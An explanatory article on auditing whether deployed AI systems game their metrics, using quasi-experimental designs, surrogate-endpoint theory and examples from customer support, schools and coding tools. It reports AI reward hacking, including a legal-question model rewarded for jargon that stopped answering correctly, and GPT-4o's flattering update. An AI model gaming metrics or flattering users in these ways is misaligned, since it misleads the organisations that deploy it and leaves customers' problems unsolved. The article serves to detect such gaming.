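# Detecting metric gaming by deployed AI systems with quasi-experimental methods

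## What metric gaming is and why randomized tests may be unavailable

Metric gaming means raising a metric in ways that do not raise the result it stands for, whether or not anyone intends it. Economists and social scientists described the pattern in the 1970s. It matters for AI because developers train many systems to score well on a metric, and the organisations that deploy them then judge them by a metric too. An auditor who suspects gaming has to show that the system raised the metric and that the result failed to rise with it. A randomized experiment would be the best way to show both, but often nobody can run one by the time the suspicion arises. The auditor then turns to quasi-experiments, which are designs from the social sciences for estimating the effect of something the researcher did not assign.

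### An invented support assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company adds an AI assistant to its customer-support chat. The share of chats that end with the status "resolved" rises from 62% before the launch to 74% after it. The company also tracks the share of customers who do not return with the same problem within 14 days, which was 70% before the launch.

The share of resolved chats is the indicator, the measure the company uses to judge the assistant. The share of customers who do not return is the outcome, the result the indicator should represent. If the assistant gives better answers, both should rise. But the resolved share can also rise without customers' problems being solved, because the software now closes a silent chat after two minutes instead of ten, or because the link to a human agent has moved to a place where few people find it. A real deployment may well mix the two,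 with some of the 12-point rise coming from better answers and some from changes like these, so the auditor wants to know how much of the rise is due to gaming as well as whether gaming occurred.

The invented indicator is close to what the industry counts. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 when its AI agent Fin resolves a conversation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. Intercom therefore bills for a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the chat to a person. It drops the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation. On the company's forum, one customer, Scott (2026), reported in *Building a 1st Time Right Metric* that 20% of resolutions at a single firm were confirmed and 80% were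 assumed because the customer left without asking for more. Another customer, Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked for a count of people who open a new conversation within a chosen time, which is nearly the 14-day outcome above. Intercom marked the request as released in June. Zendesk, a competitor, allows 72 hours for the customer to come back and has an AI review the whole conversation before it counts a resolution. A different definition of "resolved" would give a different rate from the same chats.

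### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved steadily with it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became the target, as Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart generalized that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell reached much the same idea independently and, according to Manheim (2020) in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, apparently earlier. Campbell was concerned that people corrupt a social indicator once decisions depend on it.

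*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, any of which could affect the support assistant. The regressional variant is selection on noise. If a company tries twenty versions of the assistant and keeps the one with the highest resolved share, that version's score is due partly to quality and partly to luck. In the extremal variant, pressure pushes the metric out of the range where it tracked the goal. This might happen at a resolved share of 95%, where the last chats to be labeled resolved are ones that no assistant can solve. In the causal variant, someone changes the metric in a way that does not advance the goal, for instance by shortening the timeout. The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own aims, such as a vendor who earns a fee per resolved chat and makes the human agents hard to reach.

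Manheim and Garrabrant give a one-line model of the regressional variant, M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G the goal. If G and the noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally from version to version, a version that scores 6 points above average on M is, on average, only 3 points above average on G, and the other 3 points are noise. Noise that comes from pure luck fades in the next month's data, but noise with a lasting cause, such as a closing phrase after which customers happen to stop typing, stays in the metric for as long as the version runs. This effect occurs even when nobody cheats, and they argue that no choice of metric avoids it, since every inexact metric has some noise to select.

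### Where the gaming comes from

One source of metric gaming is the model's training. Developers cannot optimize what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, a score built from human ratings, other models' labels or automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for training that raises the proxy while making the true objective worse. Metric gaming is broader, because it requires only that the outcome fail to improve, not that it get worse.

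Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, give a small, clean example of metric gaming. They trained an open language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length but not for correct answers. Over some 15,000 scored replies, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. They also logged a true score, not used in training, which gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed near zero throughout. The replies grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer line fell from 90% before training to 11% after. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. The true score barely changed because near-chance guessing averages about zero and a missing answer also scores zero. An auditor with only that score would have reported a flat outcome even though the model now rarely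 answered correctly. The set-up is artificial, since few developers would leave correctness out of the reward altogether.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to the widely used model GPT-4o, for which the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. According to the company's early assessment, several changes, including the added ratings, combined to cause this unintended behavior. Training on the metric that customers pay for is now commercial practice as well. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had trained Fin's model by reinforcement learning on resolution outcomes, and that Fin's average resolution rate had risen from 23% at its first launch to 67%.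 This increase is not evidence of gaming, because better answers would also raise the rate, and telling the two apart requires a second metric.

The people who use a system can also inflate its numbers, with or without meaning to. A customer may click "yes, solved" just to get rid of a pop-up. Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and ranked staff by the tokens, or units of text, that they ran through AI tools. Some employees then automated needless work to climb the ranking, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. Meta and Amazon soon scrapped the tracking, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's ranking measured the use of AI rather than the performance of an AI system, but there too the users inflated the numbers.

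Managers with a target were behind the Amazon ranking, but a target can do damage even when everyone working under it means well. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts grading by the number of questions. Pupils then ask questions that hold up the class. Thomas and Uminsky describe English hospitals that had a four-hour limit for emergency patients. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen in time, but only 69% of patients in a survey agreed. Some hospitals had cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency room. Similarly, a support manager who must reach 75% resolved by the end of the quarter may shorten the timeout and sincerely think of it as tidying up the queue. The auditor doesn't have to consider motives, because the test concerns only what happened to two numbers.

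### Counterfactuals and causal effects

The 12 points are the difference between two periods, and other things besides the assistant may have changed between them. To measure the assistant's effect, the auditor needs the counterfactual, which is what the resolved share would have been if the company had not deployed the assistant. The causal effect is the observed value minus the counterfactual value. Suppose the company rewrote its help pages in the same month, and that change alone would have brought the share to 65%. The assistant's effect is then 74 − 65 = 9 points.

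Applying the same subtraction to the outcome can change the conclusion about whether the assistant helped. If 70% of customers do not return both before and after the launch, but a faulty product update would have lowered that share to 66% without the assistant, then the assistant raised it by 4 percentage points, even though a before-and-after comparison shows no change. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, describe a hypothetical case of the opposite error, in which outcomes were already improving before an organisation deployed its system. A before-and-after comparison shows a gain, but compared with the continued trend, the system made outcomes worse.

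Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so every estimate of one relies on an identifying assumption. This is a condition that must hold for the estimate to be interpreted as a causal effect, and data cannot fully test it. For example, the auditor might assume that nothing else affecting support chats changed in the week of the launch. The auditor can check the company's change log for violations but may still miss one.

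Random assignment requires much weaker assumptions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a design in which researchers randomly assign people to have access to an AI system or not, then measure outcomes in both groups. The groups are alike on average in everything else, so the group without access provides the counterfactual. The British government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)* therefore counts random allocation among the strong designs for attributing a change to its cause.

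Even a randomized trial will miss metric gaming if it tracks only the metric being gamed. Before OpenAI released the flattering update, it ran an A/B test, a live comparison of versions on a small number of users. The users seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI later conceded that the test lacked the measures that would have exposed the flattery.

### Why nobody may be able to randomize

Software is in principle easy to randomize. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, advises evaluators to consider experiments first, because providers can control who gets access to a digital service and when. In the week before launch, the support company could have randomly chosen which customers would get the assistant, but it didn't, and all of its customers now have it.

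Withdrawing a tool that people already use is harder than withholding it from the start. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in a study of 57 software developers, which randomly assigned more than 800 tasks to be done with or without AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they were keeping certain tasks out of the study for the same reason. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most. METR concluded that its data gave an unreliable signal of AI's effect on productivity, though it attributed part of the problem to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Support customers have less opportunity to avoid a random assignment that they never see, so a company willing to switch the assistant off for some of them would get more reliable data than METR did.

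The service's operator may be unwilling to run a randomized test, and an outside auditor cannot force it to. A regulator, a journalist or a business client can usually see records of what happened but cannot control the system. This also rules out the gentler option in the British guidance, which is to leave access open to all and encourage a random subset to use the system. That option works after a full launch, but only the operator can use it.

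Sometimes withholding the system would be wrong. In *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design*, Chowdhury expects ethics boards and affected communities to object if researchers deny a helpful AI service to randomly chosen people. Where the law entitles every applicant to the same procedure, a public agency could not lawfully assign applicants to different procedures at random.

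The last obstacle is that users affect one another. If half of the customers get the assistant, the queue for human agents gets shorter for the other half, who then get better help too. This narrows the gap in outcomes between the halves, so an auditor could miss a real benefit. The usual remedy is to randomize whole hospitals, schools or service centres instead of individuals, but Wilder and Zhou point out that this is of little use when the organisation has only one such group.

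### What the three designs compare

Chowdhury proposes quasi-experiments for generative AI because companies already release features to some regions or customers before others, which unintentionally creates groups to compare. Unmeasured differences between the groups are more likely to bias these comparisons than randomized tests, and Chowdhury considers the results strong directional evidence at most. In a gaming audit, the auditor applies each design twice, once to the indicator and once to the outcome.

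An interrupted time series analysis projects the trend from before the launch forward and compares it with what happened. It needs no comparison group, so it suits a company that switched all its customers over on one day. The estimate is reliable only if the old trend would have continued without the launch.

Regression discontinuity needs a cutoff that determines who gets the system. If the company sent only customers with accounts less than two years old to the assistant, the auditor would compare customers whose accounts were just under two years old with those whose accounts were just over. The two groups should be similar except that only the first was sent to the assistant.

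Synthetic control is used when a system launches in one place but not in others. If the assistant went live in one country, the auditor would build a weighted average of other countries that closely matched it before the launch, then check whether the two diverged afterwards. Difference-in-differences is a simpler method that subtracts the change in the untreated places from the change in the treated one. Chowdhury gives an example of this kind, in which a platform introduces an AI content moderator in some regions first, and evaluators compare changes in complaints, user satisfaction and moderation speed there with changes in regions that still use the old rules.

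## Stating the claim as two effects and a shortfall

The claim that the assistant games its metric involves two causal effects, the assistant's effect on the indicator (τ_M) and its effect on the outcome (τ_Y). The claim is that τ_M is clearly above zero and that τ_Y is smaller than a rise of that size in the indicator should produce. The company's dashboard shows neither effect, because both depend on what would have happened without the assistant.

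The historical slope, b, puts a number on "should". It is how much the outcome used to change, before deployment, when the indicator changed by one unit. The product b·τ_M is therefore the outcome gain that the indicator's rise would predict, and the shortfall is this prediction minus the gain the auditor estimates:

S = b·τ_M − τ_Y

Suppose the auditor estimates that the resolved share would have stayed at 62% without the assistant, so τ_M is 12 points. In the company's records from before the launch, each extra point in the resolved share was associated with a 0.6-point increase in the share of customers who did not return, so b is 0.6. If that relationship still held, the outcome would have risen by 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 points. The auditor estimates a gain of 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 2.5. The shortfall is 7.2 − 0.5 = 6.7 points. Dividing it by b gives about 11.2 points of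 the indicator. Under the pre-launch relationship, the gain in the outcome therefore accounts for less than one of the 12 points.

The auditor has to estimate both effects from the same chats over the same period. A company might count resolutions for everyone but be able to track returns only for customers with an account. If the assistant mostly helps visitors without one, the indicator rises because of people whose outcomes nobody records, and the auditor finds a shortfall that does not exist. Measuring the two effects at different times can produce the same error, because effects often shrink as the novelty wears off. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, describes a badge feature at Pinterest that raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. An auditor who measured the indicator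 in the first month and the outcome in the following year could mistake this fading for gaming. Chats from the last two weeks of data have no 14-day outcome yet, so the auditor drops them from both analyses.

### What each combination of effects supports

The table gives four patterns, with invented estimates and a slope of 0.6.

| Pattern | τ_M | τ_Y | S | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
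| Both rise | 12 | 7 | 0.2 | The service improved about as much as the indicator suggests |
| Only the indicator rises | 12 | 0.5 | 6.7 | Gaming, if no innocent explanation fits |
| The indicator rises and the outcome falls | 12 | −3 | 10.2 | Harm to customers, and possibly gaming as well |
| Neither moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | No gaming, and no measurable benefit either |

Real estimates often fall between these rows. If the indicator rises by 12 points and the outcome by 3, both have risen, but S is 4.2 points and more than half of the predicted gain is missing. An auditor who looked only at the direction of the two effects would clear the assistant. Looking only at S can also mislead. If the indicator does not move and the outcome falls by 3 points, S is 3 only because the service has become worse. A claim of gaming therefore needs both a positive τ_M and a positive S.

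A shortfall requires only that the gain be smaller than predicted. In the running example, the top of the interval for τ_Y is 2.5 points, far below the predicted 7.2. The interval also includes zero, but this does not prove that the outcome stayed flat, which would take an equivalence test (covered later).

### How uncertain the shortfall is

All three ingredients of S are estimates. The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and its square is the variance. If b comes from separate records, so that its error is unrelated to the other two, the variance of the shortfall is approximately

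Var(S) ≈ b²·Var(τ_M) + τ_M²·Var(b) + Var(τ_Y) − 2b·Cov(τ_M, τ_Y)

Suppose the estimates of τ_M and τ_Y have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.02 and zero covariance. If the auditor knows b exactly, the variance is 0.36 + 1.04 = 1.40 and the standard error is 1.18. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 4.4 to 9.0 points.

The slope b is also uncertain. With a standard error of 0.15 for b, the second term is 144 × 0.0225 = 3.24, which raises the variance to 4.64 and widens the interval to about 2.5 to 10.9. Uncertainty about the slope now makes up 70% of the variance, and collecting more chats after the launch does not reduce it. Because the formula multiplies Var(b) by the square of τ_M, this uncertainty adds the most variance where the indicator has risen most.

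The covariance is rarely zero when both effects come from the same chats. A few weeks of unusually easy questions after the launch would push both estimates up, and part of the error would cancel in the subtraction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the interval narrows slightly, to about 2.8 to 10.6. Negatively correlated errors would widen it. The auditor can avoid calculating the covariance by scoring each chat as (b × indicator) − outcome and applying the chosen design once, to that score. For a fixed b, the effect on the score is S, and its standard error already includes the covariance. The auditor then has to add only the term for b.

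### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have worked on a related problem for decades. A cancer trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so researchers measure something that changes sooner, such as tumor size, and use the treatment's effect on this surrogate endpoint to predict its effect on survival. The auditor already has estimates of both effects and wants to know whether the first correctly predicted the second.

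*Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict criterion for a surrogate endpoint. A test for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. In practice, among patients with the same surrogate history, the true endpoint must not depend on the treatment they received.

Suppose that before the launch, 93% of customers whose chats were resolved stayed away, compared with 33% of the others. This 60-point gap is the slope of 0.6. Prentice's criterion requires both percentages to be the same with the assistant as without it. If they are, moving 12 of every 100 chats from unresolved to resolved would add 7.2 customers who stay away. If the true gain is 0.5 customers per 100 chats, and the rate for unresolved chats is still 33%, the rate for resolved chats must have fallen from 93% to about 84%. A shorter timeout would cause this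 drop, because "resolved" would include customers who had only stopped typing.

When the criterion fails badly, a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome, even though the two normally improve together. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced the arrhythmias and won approval, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Sigerson and colleagues describe a milder case at Facebook, which removed some quality signals from its ranking algorithm for a random group of users. The most important of these signals targeted clickbait and pages built to show ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they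 were less active than the others.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. A higher surrogate value must go with a better outcome, the treatment must not lower the surrogate, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. The assistant fails the last condition, since 84% is less than 93%. The three conditions guarantee only that the outcome moves in the right direction, and b·τ_M needs stronger assumptions to give the right size as well.

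Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out three such assumptions. They combine one dataset that records the treatment and several short-term measures with another that records the same measures and the long-term outcome. From the second dataset they learn to predict the outcome, and they call the prediction the surrogate index. The treatment's effect on the index equals its effect on the outcome under these assumptions:

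- *Unconfoundedness*: treated and untreated people are comparable once the analysis adjusts for their characteristics before treatment.
- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's criterion holds for the short-term measures taken together.
- *Comparability*: people with the same characteristics and short-term measures have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets.

With a linear model and a single measure, the surrogate index estimate is the slope times the effect on that measure, b·τ_M. The shortfall is therefore the error that a surrogate index would have made. Athey and colleagues divide this error into two parts, which S alone cannot separate. One arises when the treatment changes the outcome among people with the same surrogate value, as the shorter timeout does. The other arises when the old data no longer describe the people in the new data, for instance because the company has started selling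 a more complicated product.

They also tested whether a slope estimated in one place works in another. A randomized trial of a job-training program in Riverside, California, had found that the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Without using the long-term results, the researchers predicted this effect from Riverside's early records and slopes from 13,725 people at three other Californian sites. The prediction was 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 6.1 with six quarters. Assuming that the effect in the first six quarters would last gave 11.7. The test was demanding because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more emphasis on training, so an early job might have been a weaker sign of later employment in Riverside. But the predictors included early values of the outcome itself, so they were much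 more closely related to it than a chat's status is to whether the problem was solved.

### Why the slope is the weak link

A quasi-experimental design can give τ_M and τ_Y a causal interpretation, but b often comes from a correlation in old records. The difficulty of a customer's problem affects both measures. A customer who wants a tracking number gets it, the chat ends as resolved, and the customer does not return, while a customer with a broken device is more likely to leave without a solution and come back. The two measures would therefore move together even if raising the resolved share helped nobody. In that case b is too large, and so is the shortfall. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same bias in surrogate indices, where ignoring the shared causes leads to overestimates of the long-term effect.

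An example from breast cancer research shows that a surrogate can correlate strongly with an outcome without predicting a treatment's effect on it. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose tumors disappeared after drug treatment before surgery later had less than half the rate of relapse and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet a drug's effect on the share of tumors that disappeared explained only 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on those later events. For another pair of endpoints, in a different group of breast cancer patients, the figure was 85%. In both cases, the surrogate was very strongly linked to the later outcome among individual patients, so researchers could not have used the strength of that link to decide which surrogate to trust.

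The best source for b is therefore a set of earlier changes to the service, each with a measured effect on both the indicator and the outcome. The experts at the workshop generally preferred slopes learned from experiments, but Sigerson and colleagues note that few platforms have enough long experiments to learn them well. At the music service Pandora, a comparison with a 21-month experiment showed that methods based on observational data often gave biased long-term estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. Two organisations at the workshop, however, found that their observational surrogates usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome. This gives an auditor only limited reassurance, because S depends on the size of the estimated effect, and a launch decision can be right when only the direction is right.

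Goodhart's law applies to the slope too, since even a causal slope may have held only while nobody was optimizing the indicator. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. If past ads were informative, people who clicked were probably interested in the product, and clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait ad attracts clicks from people who aren't interested, so the old slope predicts purchases that never happen, which is the kind of break the auditor hopes to detect.

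Slopes also change without gaming. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time until the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival across 10 early trials, but only 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to the growing number of effective treatments available after progression. Similarly, if the support company began to phone customers whose chats had ended unresolved, fewer of them would come back, and the slope would flatten. The slope also may not hold outside the range of past data, a risk known as the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. If the resolved share had never exceeded 66% before the launch, the records don't show how the next 8 points affect the number of customers who come back.

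An auditor can show how much S depends on b by recalculating it for other values of b. In the running example, S reaches zero only when b falls to 0.5 / 12, or about 0.04. With the standard errors above, the interval for S stays above zero for any fixed b greater than about 0.21. The analysis would therefore still find a shortfall even if confounding accounted for more than half of the historical slope, but the estimate would be smaller. For example, a slope of 0.3 gives a shortfall of 3.1 points instead of 6.7.

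### A randomized example from Alibaba

A randomized field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba produced a similar pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied human agents who handle refunds, exchanges and other after-sales problems by chat on Taobao, the company's main shopping platform. An AI assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, and the agent could send the text, edit it or ignore it. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents and withheld it from another 3,045. All of them had been in the job for less than a year, and together they handled about 2.56 million chats.

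Access to the assistant shortened the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2% (about 3 seconds) and the whole chat by 1.1% (about 6 seconds). The average customer rating rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale, from 3.46, and the share of dissatisfied ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. As an objective measure of quality, the researchers used the share of chats after which the customer came back with the same problem within three days. This share was 38%, and access changed it by an estimated 0.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.2.

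Agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of the chats where they had access, which dilutes these averages. So the researchers also estimated the effect of going from no use to full use among agents who used the assistant because they were given access. Ratings rose by 0.184 and problem identification became about 32% faster, but the effect on returning customers was again 0.0 points, now with a standard error of 0.9.

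Ni and colleagues attribute the gap to Alibaba's service rules, which stayed the same throughout. The assistant helped agents understand problems sooner and communicate better, but it gave them no new solutions and no authority to make exceptions. For example, a customer who was not entitled to a refund still did not get one, although the agent said so sooner and perhaps more politely.

The results differed sharply between agents. Among the fifth with the lowest ratings before the experiment, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 and had no measurable effect on returning customers. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 and raised the share of returning customers by 0.9 points. The researchers suggest that the assistant disrupted the routines of the best agents, who spent longer in other chats and answered more slowly. Part of the pattern in the ratings may be regression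 to the mean, since agents who had an unlucky month before the experiment would tend to recover without the assistant. Ratings of treated agents in the lowest fifth rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, which is about the size of the estimated effect, so the estimate leaves none of the rise to be explained by such a recovery.

Higher ratings without a drop in returning customers need not be gaming, even though they look like the second row of the table above. Customers value quicker and more attentive service even when the answer is no, and a rating is a reasonable measure of it. The assistant's effect on the likelihood of rating a chat was also close to zero, so there is no sign that it changed who gave ratings.

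The averages also do not establish a shortfall. The researchers do not report a historical slope between ratings and returning customers. If each extra rating point had gone with 5 percentage points fewer returning customers, a rise of 0.042 would predict a fall of only 0.2 points, which is well within the effect's 95% interval of about −0.4 to 0.4. The two measures also cover different chats, since customers rated only about 15% of them. The same results would have been evidence of a shortfall if Alibaba had used ratings as its measure of solved problems and each extra rating point had historically gone with a fall of more than about 9 percentage points in returning customers.

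## Choosing the outcome measure, dating the deployment and picking a design

Before estimating the shortfall, the auditor has to decide which outcome to measure, when the deployment began and which comparison to use. Mistakes in these decisions distort the estimate, and better statistics later will not correct them.

### Finding an outcome the operator does not control

A suitable outcome measure meets three conditions. The AI system cannot write to it, the people who run the system earn nothing when the measure improves, and the organisation records it in the same way before and after the launch.

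The share of customers who do not return with the same problem within 14 days seems to meet all three, but the auditor has to check how the company produces the number. If the assistant now assigns the topic labels, a returning customer may be filed under a new topic and drop out of the count. Counting any new contact about the same order avoids this. If the support manager's bonus depends on repeat contacts as well as on resolved chats, the manager has a reason to make both look good. If the company opened a phone line in the month of the launch, a measure built on chats does not count customers who come back by phone.

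Some customers don't return because they have given up, so a measure that counts every customer who doesn't return as a success includes some failures. A second outcome that someone else records, such as complaints to a consumer body, would catch some of these failures. Auditors in other fields have looked for similar records, such as satellite data to compare with readings from China's pollution monitors, or transfusion records to check hospital diagnoses.

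Ratios need extra care because the denominator can change. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulates software teams that adopt AI. In a team with weak testing and little time for review, AI-generated code raised the number of deployments by 44%, and all of the extra deployments were repairs. In other simulations, the share of deployments that failed fell partly because there were more deployments. These results are simulated, but the same arithmetic applies to any ratio. Suppose 1,000 support chats a week lead to 300 returns, so that 70% of chats lead to no return, as in the running example. If the new chat window attracts another 200 trivial questions a week and none of those customers return, the share rises to 75%, although 300 people still come back with an unsolved problem. Returns per 1,000 active customers would not change.

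### Audit tests in schools

For decades, education researchers have compared gains on high-stakes tests, whose scores have consequences for teachers and schools, with gains on audit tests, which cover roughly the same material but carry low stakes or none. If pupils have learned more, both scores should rise. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes two ways, besides cheating, that teachers can raise the high-stakes score alone. They can take time from important topics that the test leaves out, or coach pupils on incidental features of the questions. For example, one preparation book pointed pupils in Massachusetts to the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras' theorem generally had whole-number answers.

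*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) made the comparison for Texas. Pupils had to pass the state test to graduate, and the scores affected the evaluation and sometimes the pay of teachers and principals. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and each year's questions were much like the previous year's, which the state had published. The audit test was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Trained administrators give it to samples of pupils across the country, and it has no consequences for the pupils or their schools.

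The researchers expressed gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread, to put the two tests on a common scale. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color. The smallest gain on the rewarded test was about twice the largest gain on the audit test. Reading scores also rose nationally, and white pupils were the only group in Texas to gain more than their counterparts elsewhere, by 0.08 standard deviations.

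Results were better in fourth-grade mathematics, where NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole. Scores on the state test rose much more over a similar four-year period. Pupils had therefore learned more mathematics, but the state test overstated the improvement. This is the mixed case from the previous section, in which both measures rise but part of the predicted gain is missing.

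The Texas comparison has weaknesses that an audit of an AI system is likely to share. Klein and colleagues did not estimate the historical slope from earlier years. They treated it as 1, so that a gain of one standard deviation on the state test should bring an equal gain on NAEP, though they accept that the gains need not match exactly if the tests cover different skills. Only Texas used the state test, so they had a national trend for the outcome, NAEP, but not for the indicator, the state test. The group of pupils tested may also have changed. They cite evidence from another critic of the Texas results that the state excluded a growing share of pupils with disabilities, which would inflate even the small NAEP gains.

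That critic, Haney, also checked against a test of college readiness in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of pupils passing all three parts of the state's graduation test rose by 20%, while the share passing all three parts of the college test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. A fall that large may partly reflect a change in who took the college test.

Klein and colleagues also tested about 2,000 pupils at 20 schools and found that a school's average on the state test was almost unrelated to its average on other tests. Lorence, in *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, disputes this using data on all eligible pupils in Texas, whose state scores correlated moderately to highly with their answers on another reading and mathematics test. The rebuttal weakens the evidence from the 20 schools, but it does not explain the gap in gains, because coaching that added the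 same number of points to every pupil's score would leave the correlation unchanged.

*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites studies that found similar gaps elsewhere, with gains on state tests two to six times those on NAEP. In New York, eighth-grade state mathematics scores rose nearly seven times as much over three years as NAEP scores did over a four-year period that included those three.

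Often no suitable audit test exists for the grade or year, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed hiding audit questions inside the rewarded test, for example a Pythagoras question whose answer is not a whole number. In three pilots in New York, Koretz and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary and audit questions was related to signs of test preparation in many trials, such as a pupil scoring just below the pass mark the year before, but they found no such relationship in others. A support company could do something similar by phoning a random sample of customers whose chats it had marked as resolved, without telling the assistant's vendor which ones. The calls would have to start before the launch to give the auditor a baseline.

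### Following the chain from activity to value

Many AI systems have more than one outcome to measure. A coding tool produces code, which may become part of a product, which may be released to the public, and people may then use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects.

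The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a non-adopter who was active on the same calendar date one year earlier and had a similar record over the preceding weeks. They used the earlier year because a developer who seemed to be working without AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. Before adoption, the two groups' activity moved in parallel. The table shows the estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that complete code as the developer types and for agents that write and edit code alongside the developer.

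| Stage | Autocomplete | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions published) | +10% | +20% |

Adding agents that work without supervision brings the cumulative effect of all three kinds of tool to 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

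A coding tool's effect can shrink at each step from writing code to releasing software, so a company that judged its tool by lines of code could overestimate the effect on releases many times over. But this shrinkage is not evidence of gaming, because it can also occur when every line of code is useful. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide that a version is ready, and the tool may not speed up any of that.

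Demirer and colleagues model this with a formula for how much of a gain passes to the next stage. If output at one stage is multiplied by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The best fit for autocomplete is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Lines of code rose by 228%, so A = 3.28 and the formula predicts a rise of about 54% in files. Putting each result back into the formula gives predicted rises of 30% for commits and, at the end of the chain, 9% for releases. The estimated rises were 51% for files, 36% for commits and 10% for releases. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of code would raise files by only 59%.

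An auditor should compare the later gain with a prediction of this kind rather than expect equal percentages. The good fit is weak evidence for the model because the researchers chose its two parameters to match these same estimates. With the same parameters, the model underpredicted files, commits and pull requests for coding agents by about two-thirds, which the researchers attribute to agents helping directly at later stages.

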